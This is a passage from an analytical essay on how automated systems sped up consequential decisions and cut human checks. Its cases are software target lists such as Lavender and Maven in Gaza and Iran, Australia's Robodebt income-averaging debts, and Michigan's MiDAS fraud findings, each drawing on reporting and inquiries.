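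The treatment of survivors suggests that detention was again the difficult step. Two men were still clinging to the wreck after the first strike when another missile killed them. The White House said the commander had acted lawfully to destroy the boat. Critics pointed to the Pentagon's own manual on the laws of war, which gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. In October 2025 the Navy rescued two men from a semi-submersible vessel and sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there. Later that month another strike left a survivor whom Mexican searchers never found. If the United States had held any of these men as wartime prisoners, they could have challenged their detention before an American judge, and with it the government's claim that it was in an armed conflict.

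The US could still capture a target when the president wanted him badly enough. In January 2026, US forces used about 150 aircraft in a raid on Caracas to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York, where he was under indictment, to face trial. Maduro, whom prosecutors accused of leading the trafficking, got a lawyer and a judge, while crews accused of carrying the cargo got neither.

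Congress did not stop the strikes. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end strikes that Congress had not authorised, and in December the House rejected a similar one by 216 to 210. Lawmakers did examine the killing of the two survivors, and withheld part of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over the unedited video.

Civil liberties groups sued in December 2025 to obtain the Justice Department opinion that justifies the campaign. The following month, relatives of two Trinidadian men, Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, sued the government over a strike in October 2025. The relatives say the men were travelling home from Venezuela, where they had been fishing and doing farm work. They rely partly on the Death on the High Seas Act of 1920, which lets families seek compensation for wrongful deaths at sea. The al-Aulaqi families lost because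 no statute offered them damages, and the 1920 act may help the relatives overcome that obstacle.

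## Target lists made by software

In 2011, before the United States put a named suspect on its strike list, intelligence staff built a case against him and officials up to the president reviewed it. Software now does much of the staff's work. It searches phone data, drone video and satellite images for people or buildings that resemble known targets, and it can propose thousands. Analysts no longer build each case, so the scarce resource is the approving officer's time.

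### From data to strike

Modern militaries all choose and attack targets in much the same way. Sensors and informants supply data, and someone picks out possible targets. Staff then work out who or what each one is, where it is, and whether the law allows an attack. A commander approves the targets that remain, often with a lawyer's advice, and a unit fires. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage.

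Software can help at nearly every step, but it changes the process most when it selects the targets. A program can compare millions of records with a pattern, so the time analysts need for each case no longer limits the length of the list. Analysts also lose the chance to notice a weak case. Unless someone adds a new check, the approving officer may be the first person to consider a target.

### Lavender

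The best-known account of such a system is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior. An officer first had to complete a procedure called incrimination, which involved cross-checking the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, finding his address and establishing when he was home. Officers could manage this procedure when there were only a few dozen targets.

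After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people, the army extended this treatment to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, and it used Lavender to find them. The program learned the characteristics of known militants, then rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Officers chose a cut-off, and anyone above it became a potential target. The list peaked at about 37,000 names.

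Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% of the people belonged to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army allowed them to act on the list without looking at the evidence behind a name. For junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

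An error rate of 10% means 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000, though the army did not strike everyone listed. The real rate may have been higher at times. The same officer said that staff lowered the cut-off when targets ran short, and that broader definitions of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The sample measured errors only at the cut-off in use when staff drew it. Checking for a man's voice also could not catch what the officer described as the usual mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

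The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants and said it uses no AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said that its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

In footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, an Israeli intelligence commander described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. That is hard to reconcile with part of the denial, though he too stressed that humans make the decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether officers followed the directives in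 the first weeks of the war. Quoting the directives does not show what officers did, and six anonymous accounts are not enough to settle the question completely.

According to the officers, the army first decided to bomb junior militants in their homes, and incrimination was then too slow. But the wish for speed was older than this decision. In a 2021 book, the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 had described people as a bottleneck in finding and approving targets. The policy would also have achieved little without a way to find tens of thousands of men.

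According to one officer, the army stopped the mass strikes on junior militants mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Others mentioned American pressure. The first officer said the strikes ended within the first week or two of the war, which is hard to reconcile with the list being approved about two weeks in. If he is right about the reason, the need to conserve bombs limited the killing when the work of identifying targets no longer did.

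### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American system is Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software to search drone footage, much of which nobody had time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven puts satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map, where image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the box, compare the weapons within reach and order the strike in the same program.

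Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use it to list, say, radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, while The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The military reportedly also used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic and turned to other suppliers after the company refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

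*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Army leaders wanted to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

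Those figures are capacities, but actual totals are available from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS calls the first-day figure ten times what was possible before Maven, but Manson told Tech Policy Press that AI was not necessarily the reason. Officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years, and a military with a long list ready can strike quickly on the first day, however it made the list.

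### Review time per target

Suppose that 20 officers each work 12 hours a day and do nothing except review targets. Together they have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes.

| Targets per day | Review time for each |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| 340 (average in Iran) | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 (Maven's reported capacity) | 3 minutes |
| 12,000 (the army's hourly goal, kept up for 12 hours) | 1 minute 12 seconds |

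The figure of 20 officers comes from the army's exercises, so these calculations are illustrations, not estimates of what happened in Iran. A target prepared months ahead may have had far more attention, and if a target needs two reviewers, each has half as long to review it. By the same calculation, 20 officers could approve all 37,000 of Lavender's names in less than a day at 20 seconds a name, but would need about five months at an hour a name.

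Maven's defenders can reasonably answer that the software mainly saves time on gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. A team of 2,000 working the same hours on 1,000 targets a day would have 24 staff-hours for each target, but on Cukor's figures only 43 minutes of that would be analysis. If software did all the gathering, a team of 20 would have 14 minutes to analyse each target, about a third as long, despite having a hundredth of the staff.

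Cukor's percentages are a rough estimate from someone with a stake in the project. They also leave out any checking that happens during gathering, because a person who has to fetch two old records may notice that they conflict.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children; other counts run as high as 175. Just Security reported that fragments and video pointed to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have in this conflict.

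The school had once stood inside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military building.

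According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. In the same article, Palantir, which supplies Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had issued repeated warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). This is worse than what the previous account described, but the two accounts may concern different software.

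How much AI contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, is still in dispute. In March officials called the strike a probable human error, and Semafor's sources agreed (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Its account of the Pentagon's review also listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts (cited in Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026).

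These explanations are compatible. An outdated database entry can cause a disaster without any AI, but hundreds of new locations were reportedly added to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war (Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*), and each addition left less time to recheck old entries.

Software was only one reason for weaker checks. In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, months before the war, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

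The military opened an independent investigation in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved in the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon that month whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and in July lawmakers demanded the findings. The Pentagon had not released them by late November. A UN mission said it had grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

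### Which checks became shorter

The law of war does not give a target a hearing. It puts three duties on the attacker instead:

- Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm.

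All three require someone to judge the particular case. The Lieber Institute points out that facial recognition can match a face to a name but cannot determine whether the person is a civilian or a fighter who is out of action and therefore protected.

The officers' accounts from Gaza describe cuts to all these duties. Officers checked that the target was a man instead of examining the evidence. In the first weeks, they applied a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant instead of weighing each strike. People set this allowance, but officers said it saved time and so sped up the production of targets. Sometimes nobody confirmed that the target was still at home, and the bomb killed his family or neighbours but not him.

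Verification failed at Minab. Officers mistook the school for a naval building and had no reason to expect children inside, so the other two duties did not protect the children.

### Whether software can reduce civilian harm

The older methods were not safe either. Probasco describes manual targeting as inefficient and prone to error, and in 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, with no AI involved. Software does not get tired or angry, and one of the Lavender officers said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A program could also compare new satellite images with old ones across a whole target list, which might well have exposed the mistake at Minab. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING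 OVERHAUL*.

There is little evidence so far that the software benefits civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Civilian harm rose, and Shabibi found no sign that the software had reduced it. It is unclear whether Maven caused the increase, because the government keeps secret which strikes used it and Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

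Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and helicopters attacked it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not tell from the detection who was in it.

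The clearest reported safety gain is for American aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force commander who said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them. He thinks checking the results after a strike matters more than whether a human or a machine chose the target.

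## Australia's automated welfare debts (Robodebt)

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. It relied on data matching, the practice of comparing two sets of records by computer and treating a mismatch as a reason to act. The scheme had several official names, but the public called it Robodebt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 debts raised without a legal basis against 526,000 people.

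A wrong debt can be reversed, and the government eventually refunded or cancelled A$1.751 billion, but that took more than four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later examined why it took so long. Two departments shared responsibility. Human Services ran the scheme and paid benefits under the name Centrelink, while Social Services handled welfare policy and law.

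### How officers used to check

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who loses their job gets help when they need it. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, while employers reported to the tax office and often gave only a total for the year. If the two records disagreed, the recipient might have under-reported, or the records might have covered different periods.

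Human Services had been matching these records for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview of its findings, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department picked out the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of an overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation. If there wasn't one, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records, and only then decided whether the person owed anything.

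Officers occasionally used income averaging, which divides a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights and treats the result as what they earned in each. Usually, the recipient agreed that this matched their real earnings. Averaging is accurate for someone on a steady wage.

### What the automated system did

Robodebt made averaging the default. The process had five steps:

1. The system compared the income an employer had reported with the income the recipient had declared.
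2. If they differed, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, gave an explanation the system did not accept, or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.
4. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.
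5. The department demanded the sum of these overpayments, often with a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and is then unemployed for 13. Under simplified rates, she receives $600 a fortnight while unemployed, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. She correctly reports no earnings for the fortnights she is unemployed. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and averaging turns this into $1,000 a fortnight.

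| Per fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 600 |
| Earnings after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | 175 | 175 |
| Alleged overpayment | 0 | 425 |

The averaged income is 850 above the threshold, so the system calculates that her benefit should have been 425 lower each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt is 5,525, about 70% of the support she received, and a 10% penalty would raise it to 6,077.50. She actually owes nothing, since the average is correct for the year but doesn't match her income in any of the 26 fortnights. By the same calculation, she could have claimed 175 a fortnight while she was earning 2,000.

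The welfare researcher Peter Whiteford recalled in Austaxpolicy that in 2017 he thought Centrelink couldn't possibly have done this. But Human Services had evidence of the problem before the launch. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount an officer calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The figure counts any difference, however small, so it does not show how many people owed nothing, but it was still a clear warning against averaging without other evidence.

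### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, the department had the burden of proving that someone owed a debt. If an officer could not find out when the person had earned their money, the department had no sound basis for a debt. Under Robodebt, missing evidence led to a debt automatically.

Recipients were often less able than the department to get that evidence. The letters asked about wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on welfare. The department could legally compel employers to hand over pay records, but stopped using that power routinely.

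When the department tested the process on 2,600 recipients in 2015, about 60% did not respond to its letters. Former recipients had moved house or stopped checking their government online accounts. Officials had also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

Replying could make things worse. The website showed people their employer's total and asked them to confirm it. Many did because the total was correct for the year, and nothing warned them that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online version. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

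The government nevertheless used the number of debts as evidence that the scheme was working. The Canberra Times' *Four of five robodebt reviews hit with a debt as cost revealed* quotes a submission to a parliamentary inquiry in which the agency said that four out of five people reviewed had not reported accurately. This reasoning was circular because people who did not respond were given a debt, so the share of reviews that ended in a debt partly measured how many people had failed to disprove it.

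### The number of reviews and what they cost

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | About 20,000 letters a week from September 2016 |
| Period examined | One year at a time | Several past years at once |
| Who obtained the pay records | An officer, from the employer | The recipient |
| Result if there were no records | No sound basis for a debt | A debt from averaged income |

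Twenty thousand letters a week is about a million a year, roughly 50 times the old annual number of reviews. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which officers would have needed 43 years to examine at the old pace.

Officials had chosen the scheme on its expected cost, but the automated reviews were fairly expensive. According to figures in The Canberra Times, the government had spent A$600 million on more than a million reviews, or a little under A$600 each. The department had expected almost no staff involvement, but had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries because the online system worked so badly. Without a comparable figure for the old checks, it isn't clear how much cheaper the new ones were.

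The savings were also much smaller than promised. The government expected A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt. The first 866,857 reviews were supposed to bring in A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 each. By the time of the parliamentary submission, the department had recovered A$785 million from over a million reviews. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. If those figures cover the same recoveries, the department kept about A$39 million, compared with A$600 million in costs. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives a higher cost of A$971 million across government agencies, excluding compensation and the A$30 million inquiry.

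One reason for the shortfall is that officers had already examined the strongest cases. Each year they checked the 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. Manual checks were expensive, so the department had limited them to strong cases. Under Robodebt, it pursued the weaker ones with a less accurate method.

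### Whether low cost was the cause

Computers had been matching tax and welfare records long before 2015, so the technology alone cannot explain the change. Averaging did not depend on automation either. From July 2015, before the online system was finished, staff ran a manual version of the scheme that also raised averaged debts against people who did not reply. The greatest saving came from no longer asking employers for evidence, and a department can stop asking with or without software. Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, similarly describes Robodebt as little more than an existing process with the human investigation removed.

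The motive for the scheme was political. The government elected in 2013 had promised to control the budget, and Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Compliance managers were under pressure to carry out more reviews. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, attributes the scheme to "clawback logic", in which recovering money from citizens becomes the purpose of automation at the expense of other values. The Royal Commission heard that actual fraud in the welfare system was minuscule.

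Officials wanted more reviews because of the demand for savings, but they could promise A$1.1 billion only by using a method that skipped the evidence. On this account, Robodebt is a clearer case of crowding out than the drone strikes, because the fast method replaced an existing procedure inside the same department. Like the strikes, though, it also reached many people whom the government would never have pursued by the slow method.

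### The harm

The demands were often for thousands of dollars. The department deducted money from people's current benefits, used debt collectors to pursue former recipients and took tax refunds. Most of its orders to seize money were generated automatically, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector. Moynihan reports that some people borrowed money or used up their credit cards after receiving the notices.

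The Royal Commission found that the scheme made many people feel like criminals. Even those who could prove they owed nothing had to spend a lot of time doing so, and others probably paid because they could not face the process or find the records. People who had been overpaid could not find out how much they owed or why.

Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that bereaved mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission. By July 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. It is hard to establish how much any one demand contributed to a suicide. But the department's inquiry into one man's death recorded that staff had known of his suicidal thoughts since 2015, yet the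 inquiry did not conclude that staff should have marked his file as vulnerable. Under the old procedure, an officer would have read the file before raising a debt.

### Legal advice that nobody acted on

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services saw its main problem and advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Morrison signed a brief stating that the plan would need new legislation. Such a law would have changed the basis on which people had received support years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament.

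Officials instead removed averaging from the description of the proposal. The version that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention it and said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared.

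By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts, and the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had work on the advice stopped because it might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to an outside investigator. A lawyer at Social Services wrote an opinion that month or soon after, which accepted averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court decision in support. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department left it as a draft and did not act on it.

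### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, although the debt notices made it almost impossible to work out what had gone wrong. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. Each ruling applied to only one case, so Human Services would obtain other evidence for that person, as the tribunal had directed, and keep averaging everyone else's income.

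If the department thought the rulings were wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's higher tier, and under its own litigation principles it should have considered doing so. An appeal would have put the whole scheme at risk, while accepting a loss usually meant giving up one debt. The tribunal did not publish its lower-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had worked. The head of Social Services was legally required to have "due regard" to relevant rulings, but nobody enforced this.

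Appeals therefore helped the people who made them but did not correct the system. The tribunal had found the central error, yet the department kept using the same method even after repeated defeats. This weakness is different from low appeal rates, which make a bad system look accurate.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services gave him its new opinion supporting averaging but initially withheld the 2014 advice against it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data. That was untrue, because the plan had always included this step. In any case, letting recipients correct the figures would not make it lawful to rely on them when a recipient did not reply.

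The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

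Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure. By the end of his inquiry he had two contradictory legal opinions and a weak explanation for the contradiction, yet he chose not to raise the question of legal authority in his April 2017 report. He criticised the technical faults but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report to anyone who questioned the scheme, including a Senate committee that had criticised it. He raised the legal problem again in 2018, but Human Services dissuaded him from including it in his 2019 report.

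Tudge made some changes in early 2017, including a manual step, a form of human sign-off, before the system could calculate an averaged debt. But the government continued to use averaging for more than two years. A whistle-blower had told the press that officers could not check the system's results against evidence already supplied by recipients or employers. A staff member required to apply averaging will approve the same wrong debt the software would have produced.

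### How the scheme ended

The government changed course because of two Federal Court cases in 2019. In March that year, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt of the first applicant, Masterton, whose income had varied. Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the same period.

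The government settled the case of the other applicant, Deanna Amato, in November 2019. It accepted a public declaration by the court, which the tribunal rulings had not produced, that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Shortly before the settlement was formalised, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

On the day of that announcement, 19 November 2019, recipients launched a class action. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose against the recipients' claim for unjust enrichment, which is a claim to recover money that someone has no right to keep. The government then announced the refunds and cancellations. It settled the class action for A$112 million in compensation on the day the trial was due to begin. Money magazine reports that more than half of those compensated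 received less than A$300, and a quarter less than A$50.

Claimants later appealed, arguing that this was inadequate. Carney reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each, and payment is due before the end of 2026. The government also announced legislation to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, so that they would not reduce anyone's support.

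Carney puts the total of cancelled debts, refunds, settlements, and legal and other costs at A$2.4 billion. Compensation made the scheme a financial failure, as it can in the example of the 100 files. But most of these costs came after 2019, too late to influence the officials who had counted the savings in 2015.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, and Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, says the government accepted 56 of them in full or in principle. Several deal directly with the failures of 2014 to 2019:

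- Proposals to Cabinet should include any legal advice on whether the plan needs new legislation.
- The tribunal's successor should publish lower-level welfare decisions that reach important legal conclusions.
- Agencies and their staff should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.
- People affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review, and experts should be able to examine the rules in the software.
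- Some public body should have the power to audit automated decisions.

Carney says the government has largely completed its accountability reforms, and tests them by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality, or one based on a large language model. He concludes that individuals now have adequate ways to correct errors in their own cases, but that the reforms do little about the pressures that lead governments to build such schemes. The workings of the new scheme would probably also stay secret. A challenge like the Amato case might not stop an inaccurate but lawful scheme, since the court could stop Robodebt because averaging broke the law.

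### Job-seeker penalties after Robodebt

The Targeted Compliance Framework has been a test of how much changed after Robodebt. This partly automated penalty system can suspend, and eventually cancel, the payments of people on income support who miss compulsory activities such as appointments with an employment service. A different department, Employment and Workplace Relations, administers it.

According to Shepparton News, laws introduced after the Robodebt scandal required agencies to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cutting off payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explained in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* that the department had developed the change itself but failed to put it into its policies, processes and software. The Ombudsman found that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024. Economic Justice Australia, a network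 of welfare lawyers, estimates from its own analysis that illegal cancellations affected roughly 310,000 people.

The official response was better than it had been to Robodebt. The department suspended one cancellation power in September 2024, and in November its staff told the Ombudsman that cancellations under another might be illegal. It paused more powers in 2025 and published the results of outside reviews. The Ombudsman's two reports that year criticised the cancellations and the slow, unfair efforts to put them right. Since October 2026 the department has been inviting people to apply for compensation, instead of waiting for a class action. This suggests officials had become more willing to admit a legal problem, although they took more than two years to find this one.

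The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two of the paused powers on 26 October 2026, according to its *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. It can again cancel payments when someone does not reconnect with their employment service within four weeks, and suspend them when someone refuses suitable work. Duggan (2026), who heads the department, had made the restart depend on software tests, better guidance and extra safeguards in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Duggan said the other powers would stay paused until people were involved in key parts of the decisions, probably in early 2027.

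Welfare groups objected that the department had not shown it had fixed the faults. One safeguard, the Digital Protections Framework, was still unfinished when the penalties returned. A 2022 law called for this set of rules for using technology in these decisions, and the Ombudsman had told the department to comply. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the replies.

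Automated suspensions had never stopped. In August 2025 ACOSS, the main body for Australian welfare charities, said that hundreds of thousands of people were still having payments suspended each quarter. A suspension takes effect before anyone has heard the person's explanation. It may be brief, and the person can get the money back by reconnecting, but someone who relies on the payment for food or rent may not be able to wait. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that callers to the department's helpline routinely waited more than three hours for help with a penalty they considered unfair.

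## Automated fraud findings in Michigan and the Netherlands

Under Robodebt, the Australian government mostly claimed that people had been overpaid. In the same decade, officials in Michigan and the Netherlands used software in campaigns against people they accused of fraud. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which a mismatch between two records cannot prove. A fraud accusation also does more damage than a debt caused by a mistake, because the agency can add penalties and refuse the relief it gives for honest errors.

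### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit over the system. MiDAS compared a person's benefit claims with employers' records. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post.

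If a claimant did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant denied any intent to deceive. The software could not determine what a claimant had intended.

The form made it easy to give a damaging answer. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, summarised in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the form asked claimants why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, and one option was "I needed the money". It did not explain why the agency suspected them. Many people never saw the form because MiDAS posted it to their online benefit accounts. The agency was checking claims up to six years old, and people who had long since returned to work had little reason to log in.

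A claimant had 30 days to appeal against a finding of fraud. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for the overpayment, interest and a penalty. The penalty was four times the overpayment in all but the smallest cases. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095. If a claimant did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

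Bridge Magazine interviewed four of the people affected. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, learned of the accusation when his pay cheque was reduced in March 2015. The agency said he owed $84,000, apparently over benefits he said he had already defended successfully before an administrative judge. Nancy DeRocco's alleged overpayment of about $3,000 grew to more than $14,000 with penalties and interest. She asked the agency to waive the debt because of hardship, but it refused, saying the debt resulted from fraud. She then filed for bankruptcy.

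MiDAS also used income averaging, the method behind Robodebt, but over a 13-week quarter. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 in early 2014 before his employer laid him off, then nothing for the rest of the quarter. His earnings averaged about $724 a week over the quarter, so he appeared to have been working while he claimed benefits. He took his pay stubs and layoff notice to the agency's office three times without success. The agency seized a tax refund of about $8,500 and returned it in the summer of 2015, after he found a lawyer.

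### What the software replaced

Before MiDAS, the agency's questionnaires gave specific facts about the suspected overpayment, and staff had to use judgement to decide each case. According to the district court's ruling on whether *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* should go to trial, the state's tender required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and decide cases on existing information when someone did not reply.

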